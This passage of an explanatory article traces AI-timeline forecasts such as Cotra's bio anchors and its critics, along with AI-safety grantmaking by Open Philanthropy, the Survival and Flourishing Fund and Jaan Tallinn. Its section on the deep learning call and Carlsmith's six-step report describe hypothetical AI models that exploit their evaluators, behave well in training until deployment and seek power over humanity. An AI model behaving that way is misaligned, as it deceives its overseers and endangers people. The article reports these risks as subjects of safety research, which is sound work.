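The weights are an obvious weakness. Using the same round inputs as above, the short-horizon anchor gives a date of about 2034, the medium-horizon anchor 2043 and the long-horizon anchor 2055. The forecast therefore shifts by about 20 years depending on how long a model's training tasks must be, which no experiment in 2020 could settle. Cotra set the weights by her own judgement. She published the model so that others could enter their own values, and wrote in the *Draft report on AI timelines* that her numbers were "very much in flux".

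Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, rejected compute-based forecasts in a 2021 essay. He argued that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. Others had tried the same method before, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict human-level machines by about 2010. Yudkowsky expected AI to arrive through new ideas that would make the old compute estimates irrelevant, and he thought Cotra's median was too late.

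Karnofsky replied that most of this criticism concerned assumptions Cotra had not made. She did not claim that developers would copy the brain or that AI would appear as soon as the compute became affordable, and her model allowed for better algorithms. Another respondent disputed Yudkowsky's view that biology is inefficient, but agreed that the forecast gave too much weight to scaling up existing designs and too little to designs that scale better.

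Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's forecast was too late, since few forecasters still expect transformative AI to take until the 2050s. But progress came largely from scaling up the kind of model she had in mind, which was the part of her forecast he trusted least.

The dispute resumed in December 2025, when Yudkowsky posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. In the LessWrong discussion, he summed up his 2021 reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". A commenter answered that Yudkowsky's own record was no better, because in 2017 he had made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by January 2030.

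Another commenter compared the report with other forecasts of the time. Cotra had expected $1 billion training runs by 2025. In 2022, "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting world events, expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. Cotra's forecast was much more accurate, at least on spending.

### The 2022 update

By August 2022 Cotra had moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. Her probability that it would arrive by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. She calculated that this was equivalent to seeing evidence three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. A reader's comment on Stein-Perlman's *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (2022) gave her new estimate for 2030 as about 15%.

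The most important reason was a change in what she thought the first transformative system would have to do. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, including scientific research. She now thought it might be enough for AI to automate most AI development. If AI made that development ten times faster, ten years of progress would take one year, and systems able to do other kinds of science would soon follow.

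This also made short horizons more plausible. A model that writes and tests code gets quick feedback and has plenty of examples to learn from, so it may not need the compute-intensive ability to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently. Cotra therefore gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model scaled to about the size of the brain would be enough.

Other changes were more technical. She found that she had underestimated by nearly a factor of ten how much compute a dollar bought in 2020, and correcting this would make the 2043 date in the worked example about four years earlier. She also expected profitable AI products to attract more investment in research, which would speed up progress in hardware and algorithms.

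The continued success of scaling raised Cotra's confidence only modestly, because she had already given an 80% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would eventually work. Some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted, which she counted as a further reason to expect AI sooner, though she was unsure how much weight to give this.

By contrast, the finding by Hoffmann and colleagues that large models need more data made training look more expensive, because the report fixed the size of the model and estimated how much data it would need. A reader objected that a cheaper way of reaching the same loss ought to bring AI closer. The finding raises the cost if developers need a model the size of the brain, but lowers it if they need a certain level of performance.

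Readers also questioned Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* pointed out that researchers had measured efficiency doubling every 16 months on an image-recognition task, much faster than her 2.5 years. She had chosen the slower rate because researchers can work directly on improving a benchmark score, whereas nobody can yet measure progress towards a transformative model in that way.

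Cotra acknowledged social pressures on her estimate. Most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and very little that they were too early, which pushed her toward earlier dates. She also thought that admitting to a large change would make people doubt her earlier judgement, which pushed her to stay near her old estimate. She did not know how to correct for these pressures.

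### Where the forecasts stand in 2026

Alexander revisited the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He credits Cotra with anticipating the importance of scaling and the AI boom, but says that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". He puts current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and says later dates come mostly from people who expect present methods to fail.

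Cotra now works at METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities by how long the same tasks take human experts. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research within the year. By March she thought her January forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). Later in the year, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed her other predictions. She had predicted that AI would be unable to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She first thought she had been wrong, but on closer inspection found the case ambiguous.

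Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. An automated coder falls short of transformative AI as Cotra defined it in 2020, so these dates can't be compared directly with her median of 2050.

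### What the funders said about their giving

In her 2022 update, Cotra wrote that expecting AI sooner should in principle lead Open Philanthropy to shift money towards AI and away from areas such as pandemic risk, but that in practice it made no difference. Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI and lacked the staff to find and assess enough grants. She expected the main change in her own behaviour would be speaking more urgently when recruiting people to work on AI safety.

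Cotra was a researcher describing her employer's position, and she did not rule out an influence on later budgets. But her account fits the shortages Karnofsky described in 2016. Still, in 2021 he called the forecast the biggest influence on his expectations about AI apart from his trust in other people's judgement.

Yudkowsky believes the forecasts held funding back. He wrote in December 2025 that Open Philanthropy staff had told him to expect decisions about MIRI's grants to rest on roughly the views of Cotra and Carlsmith. Carlsmith's later report on power-seeking AI put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. One commenter replied that many of the staff expected AI sooner than Cotra did. According to this commenter, most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk, partly because staff thought they could do more good in those cases.

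Short timelines were familiar in these circles before GPT-3. In a 2017 exercise, staff of the Future of Humanity Institute forecast when they expected human-level AI. One participant later listed eight median dates from the exercise in a reply to Yudkowsky's post. They ranged from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. Those forecasts were made at the time, whereas the commenter's account of Open Philanthropy is a personal impression.

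Neither Open Philanthropy's grantmakers nor Tallinn is known to have said publicly that the scaling laws or GPT-3 led them to give more.

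## 2020 to 2022: Open Philanthropy's grants and Karnofsky's essays

Open Philanthropy's grants are more reliable evidence of the forecasts' effects than its staff's later recollections. Its AI giving grew several-fold after 2020, and some of the new money paid for research on the subjects of the forecasts, large neural networks and the growth of computing. But most of its 2021 AI funding went to groups it had already supported.

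### The large grants

These are Open Philanthropy's main AI grants dated 2020 to 2022, in millions of dollars. A dash marks a grant that the totals below count as funding for a single year.

| Award date | Recipient | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | MIRI | 7.70 | 2 years | General support |
| January 2021 | CHAI | 11.96 | 5 years | Renewal of support for the Berkeley centre |
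| January 2021 | CSET | 8.00 | – | Extra work on security and AI |
| August 2021 | CSET | 38.92 | 3 years | General support, particularly for security and AI |
| November 2021 | Redwood Research | 9.42 | – | General support for alignment research |
| 2021 | Centre for the Governance of AI | 2.54 | – | Bringing people into AI governance |
| March 2022 | MIT | 13.28 | 4 years | Research on trends in AI and computing |
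| April 2022 | Winners of the deep learning call | 16.60 | up to 2 years | Alignment research on deep learning systems |
| July 2022 | Center for a New American Security | 4.82 | – | AI policy and governance |
| August 2022 | Redwood Research | 10.70 | – | General support for alignment research |
| November 2022 | Center for AI Safety | 5.16 | – | Technical research and field-building |

CSET, the Georgetown think tank, received the most. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists the second 2021 grant at $38,920,000, while CSET put it at $42 million and expected it to last through 2025. The case for the founding grant had depended heavily on Jason Matheny, then CSET's director, but the renewal came after he left for a White House job in early 2021.

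The main newcomer was Redwood Research, a non-profit that runs experiments on aligning language models. It received about $20 million in nine months.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford, received $450,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2020 to pay for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. A committee set the amount by pooling its members' judgements, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2020)*. In 2021 GovAI received $2,537,600, more than five times as much. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes the aim of such field-building as finding capable people who want transformative AI to bring broad and lasting benefits. Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET and the Wilson Center, a Washington policy institute, were meant to give governments better training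 and advice, especially on competition between great powers.

Open Philanthropy also made smaller grants for similar purposes. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, received $2,728,319 over two years for work on AI governance. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)* records that Percy Liang's group at Stanford received $1.5 million over three years, partly to build a pipeline of younger alignment researchers. In 2022, four grants totalling $5.05 million supported SERI MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors.

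### Three totals from one set of grants

Open Philanthropy's AI grants add up to about $12.4 million for 2020, $73.3 million for 2021 and $74.4 million for 2022, counted by award year. The 2022 figure comes from 47 awards and should be close to complete. The 2020 and 2021 figures are too low because they include the large grants but only some of the small ones. For example, Karnofsky mentions several 2020 grants for research on adversarial robustness (how well a system copes with inputs designed to fool it) without giving amounts. The missing grants probably do not add up to much, since the 32 awards below $1 million in 2022 came to only $6.9 million.

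As a rough check, the trend line in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* implies about $215 million in AI grants from 2015 to 2021, at 2020 prices. The OpenAI, MIRI, fellowship and CSET grants made before 2020 account for nearly $100 million of that, which leaves at most about $120 million for 2020 and 2021. The grants counted here come to $86 million.

Dating is a bigger problem than missing grants. Karnofsky's review of 2020 counts continued support for CHAI and CSET among that year's achievements, but both grants carry a January 2021 date. The MIT grant is dated March 2022, yet it appears as a 2021 grant in Karnofsky and Berger, in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, the next annual review. (Alexander Berger became co-chief executive with Karnofsky in June 2021.) The middle row of this table moves all three grants to the years in which the reviews probably counted them:

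| Millions of dollars | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Growth from 2020 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By award year | 12.4 | 73.3 | 74.4 | 6.0-fold |
| By year of the annual review | 32.3 | 66.7 | 61.1 | 1.9-fold |
| Spread over the grant term | 19.7 | 52.1 | 81.6 | 4.1-fold |

The totals that spread each grant over its term include money from earlier grants that were still running, such as $11 million a year from CSET's founding grant. By this method, giving rises in both years, and CSET accounts for 29% of the 2022 figure. If grants are counted by award year, nearly all the growth comes in 2021 and depends heavily on two renewals that Open Philanthropy apparently decided on in 2020.

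About 87% of the 2021 total went to groups or programmes that Open Philanthropy already funded. New evidence about AI may have made those renewals larger, but a funder satisfied with its grantees would have renewed many of them anyway.

### The call for deep learning proposals

Open Philanthropy's staff had usually looked for promising people and organisations to fund, but in 2021 they invited anyone, whether at a university, at a company or working alone, to propose research on AI alignment. They defined alignment as building systems that are more capable than their designers but still reliably try to do what the designers intended.

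The call covered only deep learning, the technique of training neural networks with many layers, which also produced GPT-3. Open Philanthropy's draft, *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, set a limit of $750,000 for up to two years. Open Philanthropy raised the limit to $1 million in the published version.

Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal wrote the draft's account of the risks and warned that it might not represent the views of Open Philanthropy as a whole. They thought it plausible that later this century AI systems would do the vast majority of productive work more cheaply than people, and cited Cotra's forecast, two reports by Davidson and Karnofsky's essays in support. They feared that such systems might acquire goals nobody wanted, then seek power to pursue them. Safe systems might also be slower or more expensive to build, which would tempt companies and armies to deploy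 unsafe ones.

They focused on systems that learn from human feedback, where people score a model's behaviour and training pushes it towards higher scores. They saw two main ways this could go wrong:

- **People can't judge the behaviour well enough.** A person can check a short summary, but may not be able to tell whether a complicated business plan will do harm in ten years. A model that understood its evaluators could exploit this by acting in ways that only looked good.
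- **The model behaves well in training but badly elsewhere.** Feedback covers only the situations that come up in training. In a new situation the model might keep its skills but pursue a different goal. A sophisticated model might even behave well on purpose until people deployed it.

Open Philanthropy asked for work in four areas: measuring risks and forecasting how they would change as models improved, finding ways for people to give good feedback on tasks too hard for them to judge unaided, working out what computations a network performs (interpretability), and making models truthful without losing performance.

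Applicants had up to ten pages to explain their plans and how success would reduce the chance of power-seeking AI taking control from humanity. Beckstead and Bergal welcomed larger computing budgets than academic grants usually allow, but limited university overhead to 10% of direct costs. They also wanted a progress report every six months.

Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists awards totalling $16,604,737 under April 2022. Recipients for interpretability work included David Bau at Northeastern University, Roger Grosse at the University of Toronto and Surya Ganguli at Stanford. If every project stayed within the $1 million limit, there were at least 17 projects.

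This is the clearest sign that the forecasts influenced grants. Beckstead and Bergal used them to explain why they wanted this research, and the call accounted for 22% of the 2022 total. Another 20% went to MIT and to Epoch, a new research group, to study trends in AI, including the growth in computing that Cotra had needed to estimate. But this doesn't show that the forecasts changed how much Open Philanthropy gave, since it could have paid for the same projects by cutting something else.

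### The Most Important Century

Karnofsky set out the wider case in a 2021 series of essays on his blog, Cold Takes. Karnofsky and Berger describe the series as turning much of Open Philanthropy's research into one argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. **Economic growth can't continue at its present rate for long.** If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would become about 3 × 10^70 times larger. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Growth must eventually slow, stop or give way to something else.
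2. **AI could make growth much faster first.** Karnofsky imagined a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, meaning AI that can do all the human work needed to speed up science. For much of history, more people produced more ideas, which produced more resources and so more people. That loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. Developers could copy AI researchers as fast as they could build computers, which would restore it.
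3. **Faster progress would bring the distant future close.** Technologies that might otherwise take thousands of years could arrive within decades. They could include settlement of the galaxy and digital people, who would be detailed computer simulations of human minds. Because rulers of a digital society could control its environment, they might be able to make their political system permanent.
4. **PASTA will probably arrive this century.** Karnofsky gave a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.
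5. **People alive now can affect how it goes.** AI systems might pursue goals of their own, or a few people might use them to take power. What people do before that happens could therefore shape a very long future.

The fourth premise is the one that rests most directly on the forecasts. Karnofsky's probabilities fall between those of his two colleagues, but are much closer to Cotra's:

| | Davidson, central estimate | Cotra, 2020 | Karnofsky, 2021 |
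|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 8% | about 15% | more than 10% |
| By 2060 | 13% | more than 50% | about 50% |
| By 2100 | 20% | almost 80% | about two-thirds |

Karnofsky treated Davidson's method as a check on whether short timelines seem unreasonable before one considers the details of AI, and he considered surveys of AI researchers, rather than simply averaging the forecasts. Still, someone who trusted only Davidson would conclude that PASTA probably won't arrive this century.

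For the second premise, Karnofsky relied on another Davidson report, about whether AI could cause explosive growth, which Davidson defined as the world economy growing by more than 30% a year. Davidson found this plausible if AI could replace human workers across the economy. Partial replacement might not be enough, because the tasks that machines can't do would hold back the rest. Karnofsky accepted that this was a weak point in his argument and later wrote an essay about it. He wrote another about whether a society could make itself permanent.

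### Is this century special?

The best-known objection to claims of this kind came before the series. In 2020, William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, asked whether people now live at the "hinge of history". He thought this very unlikely before considering specific evidence, because humanity might last for an enormous number of centuries and only one can be the most influential.

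If there will be a million centuries, each has a one-in-a-million chance of being the most influential before anyone looks at the evidence. Raising that chance to 10% for this century would require evidence about 110,000 times as likely if this century is the most influential as if it is not. Arguments about future technology are rarely nearly that strong, and people in many periods have believed they lived at a turning point.

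Karnofsky replies that we already know this period is unusual, whatever we think about AI. The economy has grown very quickly for only a few hundred years, and the first premise implies that this can't continue beyond about 82 more centuries. If the turning point is equally likely to come in any of those centuries, the chance that it comes in this one starts at about 1.2%. Evidence nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would raise that chance to 10%.

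That deals with the million-to-one starting point, but not with all of MacAskill's concerns. Growth could end in stagnation instead of an explosion, and then there might be no turning point to influence. Getting from 1.2% to Karnofsky's two-thirds would also take evidence about 160 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and most of that evidence has to come from the forecasts.

### Carlsmith's six steps

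A century could be very important without AI being dangerous, so the series drew on other work by Karnofsky's colleagues to argue for the danger. In a guest post, Cotra compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can't tell a good manager from a flatterer or a schemer, since all three will do well in the interview.

Carlsmith had treated the question more formally in April 2021, in a draft report on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that are better than people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people and the world works. He then split the danger into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that all the earlier ones had happened:

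| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, of perhaps more than $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
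| 5. They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%, but it depends heavily on steps 3 and 5. Raising both from 40% to 60% gives about 12%, and lowering both to 20% gives 1.3%. In 2021 there was little direct evidence for either step's probability, since nobody had built such a system.

Shorter timelines matter much less. Cotra's forecast bears mainly on step 1, and even if such systems were certain to be possible by 2070, Carlsmith's other estimates would put the risk at only 7.9%. A donor who accepted his figures would therefore have had only a modest reason to increase spending because of GPT-3 or the scaling laws. Shorter timelines could still make the work more urgent by leaving less time to do it.

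People who worried more about AI mainly objected that 5% was far too low. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, thought the risk was much higher. Yudkowsky had warned of a general error he called the multiple-stage fallacy. When people break an event into many conditions, they tend not to raise the later probabilities enough after assuming the earlier steps have happened, so the product comes out too small. Carlsmith had made each probability conditional to avoid this, but that doesn't show whether he adjusted them enough. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

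### What the essays say about budgets

Karnofsky did not propose a budget in the series. He ended it by asking readers for vigilance, partly because he wasn't confident which actions would help and which would make things worse. He thought research on alignment and AI strategy looked useful, but a race between companies or countries to build AI first could be harmful.

A funder could accept all five of Karnofsky's premises and still keep its budget flat if it found no more good projects. Open Philanthropy had been in roughly that position since 2016. Berger also explained the 2022 budget more by the available projects than by forecasts. In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, he wrote that the number and size of good opportunities had been the main limit on longtermist spending. Longtermist fields had since "matured" enough to absorb more money, which he said was why longtermist giving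 grew in 2022.

The essays may have helped less directly, for instance by persuading researchers to enter the field and later apply for grants. They also gave Open Philanthropy's staff and applicants a shared account of what the money was for, as the deep learning call shows. But Karnofsky had decided to expand AI funding five years before he published them, so they weren't the source of the policy.

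### The plan to triple giving

On 12 May 2022, Karnofsky and Berger announced that Open Philanthropy wanted to give roughly twice as much in 2022 as in 2021, and three times as much by 2025. It had recommended over $400 million in 2021, so this meant roughly $800 million in 2022 and $1.2 billion in 2025. They planned to hire more than 30 people that year and more than 100 over four years to handle the extra grants.

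The plan covered every cause, and Karnofsky and Berger set no separate target for AI. They had tentatively set aside $500 million of the 2022 money for charities recommended by GiveWell, which work mostly on global health. They did not present the increase as a response to the forecasts, and they mentioned the Most Important Century series only in a list of recent publications.

Open Philanthropy hired 38 people over the following year but missed the spending target, recommending over $650 million in 2022. A fall in the stock market had reduced its assets, and the GiveWell charities received $350 million instead of $500 million. That $150 million cut roughly equals the gap between the target and the result. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy no longer had a definite goal for 2024 or 2025.

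Open Philanthropy's total rose by about $250 million between 2021 and 2022, but little of the growth came from AI. The GiveWell charities accounted for $50 million of the increase, and a one-off competition to fund other foundations' programmes awarded $150 million. Counted by award year, AI grants rose by only about $1 million, and their share of the total fell from about 18% to 11%.

In July 2022, two months after Open Philanthropy announced the plan, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected its AI funding to be about $70 million in 2025, slightly less than it had given to AI in 2021. If AI funding had tripled along with the rest of its giving, it would have reached about $220 million.

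## 2019 to 2022: the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the cryptocurrency donations

Open Philanthropy's staff said they wanted to give more to AI safety but lacked good projects and the people to assess them. Jaan Tallinn's giving grew partly because he promised in 2020 to give at least the value of 20,000 ether, a cryptocurrency, each year, and the price of ether then rose. Cryptocurrency also funded the largest single gifts of 2021, which went directly to two non-profits rather than through a fund.

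### Eight grant rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) completed eight grant rounds between the third quarter of 2019 and the end of 2022. It doesn't publish a total for each round, but the grants it lists add up to $46.0 million. Tallinn provided 90% of this. SFF's own account supplied $3.1 million, Jed McCaleb about $1 million, and the Casey and Family Foundation $500,000 in a single grant.

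SFF doesn't label grants by cause, so the AI share depends on a judgement about each recipient. In the table below, "mainly AI" means the recipient works chiefly on the safety or governance of advanced AI, as CHAI and MIRI do. "Partly AI" covers recipients that work on AI among other subjects or support people in the field, such as the online forum LessWrong, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Long-Term Future Fund. The remaining grants went to causes such as food supplies after a global disaster, longevity research, charter cities and growing effective altruism in general. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

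| Round | All grants | Mainly AI | Partly AI | Largest "mainly AI" recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, third quarter | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 | None |
| 2019, fourth quarter | 2.01 | 0.45 | 0.84 | Ought, 0.25 |
| 2020, first half | 1.82 | 0.56 | 0.93 | MIRI, 0.34 |
| 2020, second half | 3.61 | 1.43 | 1.92 | CHAI, 0.78 |
| 2021, first half | 9.76 | 2.77 | 5.47 | David Krueger's group at Cambridge, 1.00 |
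| 2021, second half | 9.61 | 3.58 | 3.63 | Center on Long-Term Risk, 1.22 |
| 2022, first half | 8.72 | 2.88 | 2.66 | Redwood Research, 1.27 |
| 2022, second half | 9.55 | 4.13 | 2.73 | Alignment Research Center, 2.18 |
| Total | 45.95 | 15.81 | 19.07 | |

The AI share is therefore 34% on the narrow count and 76% on the wide one. A few of the classifications are guesses. For example, SFF gave the University of Wisconsin $309,000 for "general support" with no further description, and that grant is counted as "partly AI".

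The choice between the two counts also changes the trend, as these yearly totals show (again in millions of dollars):

| Year | All grants | Mainly AI | Mainly or partly AI | SFF's own total, all causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 2020 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 2021 | 19.4 | 6.4 | 15.5 | 20 |
| 2022 | 18.3 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 16 |

Both the narrow and wide counts of AI giving roughly tripled between 2020 and 2021. In 2022 the narrow count rose by 10%, but the wide count fell by 20%, mostly because SFF gave less to LessWrong, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Long-Term Future Fund than it had in 2021.

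The last column comes from a copy of SFF's home page that Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026. The column's 2019 figure is lower than the sum of the rounds, probably because the grant list on SFF's website leaves out $1.09 million that Tallinn gave in the fourth quarter. The 2022 gap is harder to explain, but part of it may come from announced grants that fell through.

### Who received the AI money

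The largest AI grant of the period was $2,179,000 for the Alignment Research Center (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations*, 2022). Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it made its OpenAI grant, had founded the centre a year earlier. CHAI and its researchers received slightly more in total, about $2.3 million over four rounds. This included $779,000 for CHAI itself (*SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2020) and $898,000 for the work of CHAI researcher Andrew Critch (*SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2021). The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how conflict involving advanced AI could cause suffering on a vast scale, received $1,218,000.

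LessWrong and Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that now runs it, received more than any of these recipients, with a combined $3.6 million over five rounds. Many AI safety researchers publish on LessWrong, but so do people writing about medicine or productivity, so any total for SFF's AI giving depends on how much of this money is counted.

SFF's AI grants also went increasingly to new organisations. Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center and the Fund for Alignment Research, none of which existed in 2019, received 57% of the "mainly AI" money in 2022. Open Philanthropy's AI money in 2021 went mostly to groups it already funded. The growing number of organisations therefore explains more of SFF's AI giving than of Open Philanthropy's, at least for those years.

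Tallinn's $2.1 million for the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021 helped that fund grow. In March 2019 the fund paid $875,150 to 21 recipients, after an unexpected donation of about $715,000 led its managers to reopen applications, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019). Its *August 2019* (2019) lists another $415,697 for 13 recipients. The fund spent $1.4 million in 2020, and in May 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund (2021) expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million that year. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. That is about $9.1 million a year, more than six times the 2020 figure, though both figures cover all the fund's causes, not only AI safety.

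### How the S-Process works

Most funders ask a committee to agree on each grant. SFF instead asks about six people, whom it calls recommenders, to state their views as numbers, and a computer program combines them. The "S" stands for simulation. The process goes roughly like this:

1. For each applicant, every recommender draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do. The curve normally slopes down, since the first $50,000 might pay for an essential researcher and the fifth for a nicer office.
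2. The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their curves.
3. Each funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, stating how much they value letting each person direct the next dollar.
4. The program simulates the recommenders taking turns to spend. On each turn, a recommender gives the next slice of money to whichever applicant has the highest value on their own curve, allowing for what the applicant has already received.
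5. The funder looks at the result and makes final adjustments.

Suppose that a funder has $200,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally. The applicants are a laboratory, a policy group and a fellowship. The program hands out $50,000 at a time, and these are the values per dollar that Ana and Ben have entered:

| Applicant | Ana, first $50,000 | Ana, second $50,000 | Ben, first $50,000 | Ben, second $50,000 |
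|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy group | 1 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Fellowship | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Ana goes first and gives $50,000 to the laboratory, which she values at 10. Ben gives $50,000 to the policy group. On her second turn, Ana values more money for the laboratory at 7 and the first money for the fellowship at 6, so she gives the laboratory another $50,000. Ben likewise gives another $50,000 to the policy group. The laboratory and the policy group end up with $100,000 each, and the fellowship gets nothing.

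If the funder had averaged the two sets of values, the fellowship would have received $100,000, and the laboratory and the policy group $50,000 each. The fellowship's average is 6 for the first $50,000 and 4 for the second, while the other two each average 5 for the first and 3.5 for the second.

SFF built the system to have this effect. Its *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) explains that the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone quite likes. This is sensible if the best projects look strange to most people, but it also lets one enthusiast direct a lot of money to a bad idea. The funder's final adjustment is the main protection against that. In this example, the funder might move $40,000 from the laboratory to the fellowship.

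SFF changed its rules several times on what recommenders could do if they strongly objected to a grant. In 2019 any recommender could keep a grant off the official list, although the funder could still make it. In early 2020 the recommenders voted unanimously to drop this veto, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020). The veto returned for the next two rounds and was then dropped again. By 2022 recommenders could instead publicly disown a grant, which SFF marked with an asterisk. The only grant marked that year was $100,000 to the Earth Law Center (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022). Because vetoed grants could still be made without being listed, the totals for rounds with a veto may be slightly too low.

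Recommenders came from the same small community as the recipients. Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong and was also a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, served as a recommender in five consecutive rounds, and both organisations received money during that time. In the first round of 2020, McCaleb was both a recommender and a funder. SFF's announcements did not include a rule for such cases, though SFF may have had one. The overlap is not evidence of bad grants, because expert assessors in a small field will often know the applicants, but it makes six recommenders' curves less independent than six strangers' opinions would be.

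In 2022 SFF also began offering "speculation grants", which were faster payments for organisations that applied early. SFF's *SFF-2022-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022) set a limit of $200,000 for each person approving one. Applicants kept the full speculation grant even if the S-Process later recommended a smaller amount. The Foresight Institute, for instance, kept $80,000 when the process recommended $15,000. Five recipients gained this way in the first half of 2022, and the total for that round includes their extra $135,000.

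SFF estimated the size of each round before most applicants had applied. In early 2020 it planned to distribute $0.8 million to $1.5 million, and for the second half of 2021 it planned $8 million to $12 million. It expected to distribute $5 million to $10 million in the first half of 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022) estimated about $8 million for the second half. The final amounts fell within these ranges or somewhat above them. The donors had therefore largely settled the total before applicants competed for it, and the donors initiated the large increase in 2021.

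### Tallinn's pledge

Most of that increase came from Tallinn. In Tallinn, in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, he announced a page on his own site setting out his giving policies, with a commitment for 2020 to 2024. The formula appears in his yearly follow-ups:

minimum for the year = 20,000 × the lowest price of ether in that year

Tallinn based the minimum on the year's lowest ether price, so he could meet it by selling 20,000 ether at any time that year.

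For 2021 he gave the lowest price as $718.11, which makes the minimum $14.4 million. The table's prices for the other two years are approximate market lows from March 2020 and June 2022. Prices differ slightly between exchanges, and the 2020 figure is valid only if he applied the same formula in the pledge's first year.

| Year | Lowest price of ether | Tallinn's minimum | His grants in SFF rounds |
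|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $90 to $110 | about $2 million | $3.6 million |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4 million | $18.4 million |
| 2022 | just under $900 | just under $18 million | $18.3 million |

His minimum grew about ninefold in two years. It rose even in 2022, although ether lost roughly four-fifths of its value between November 2021 and June 2022. The formula uses only each year's lowest price, and ether had been even cheaper at the start of 2021.

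The pledge set a minimum for Tallinn's philanthropy as a whole. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* reports $22 million of "endpoint grants" in 2021, about 50% more than he had pledged. He seems to use that term for money that reaches the people doing the work, rather than money held by an intermediary. In 2024, the pledge's last year, he gave $51 million against a minimum of $42 million (Tallinn 2025, *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*).

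Tallinn gave more than the formula required, but the required minimum accounts for about two-thirds of what he gave in 2021. He would have owed most of the increase even if GPT-3 had never existed, provided that ether had risen as it did. That his giving multiplied after GPT-3 therefore doesn't by itself show that language models had alarmed him.

### Why Tallinn gives

Tallinn was concerned about AI long before the scaling results. He came across Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, and in the following years helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. SFF later gave money to both.

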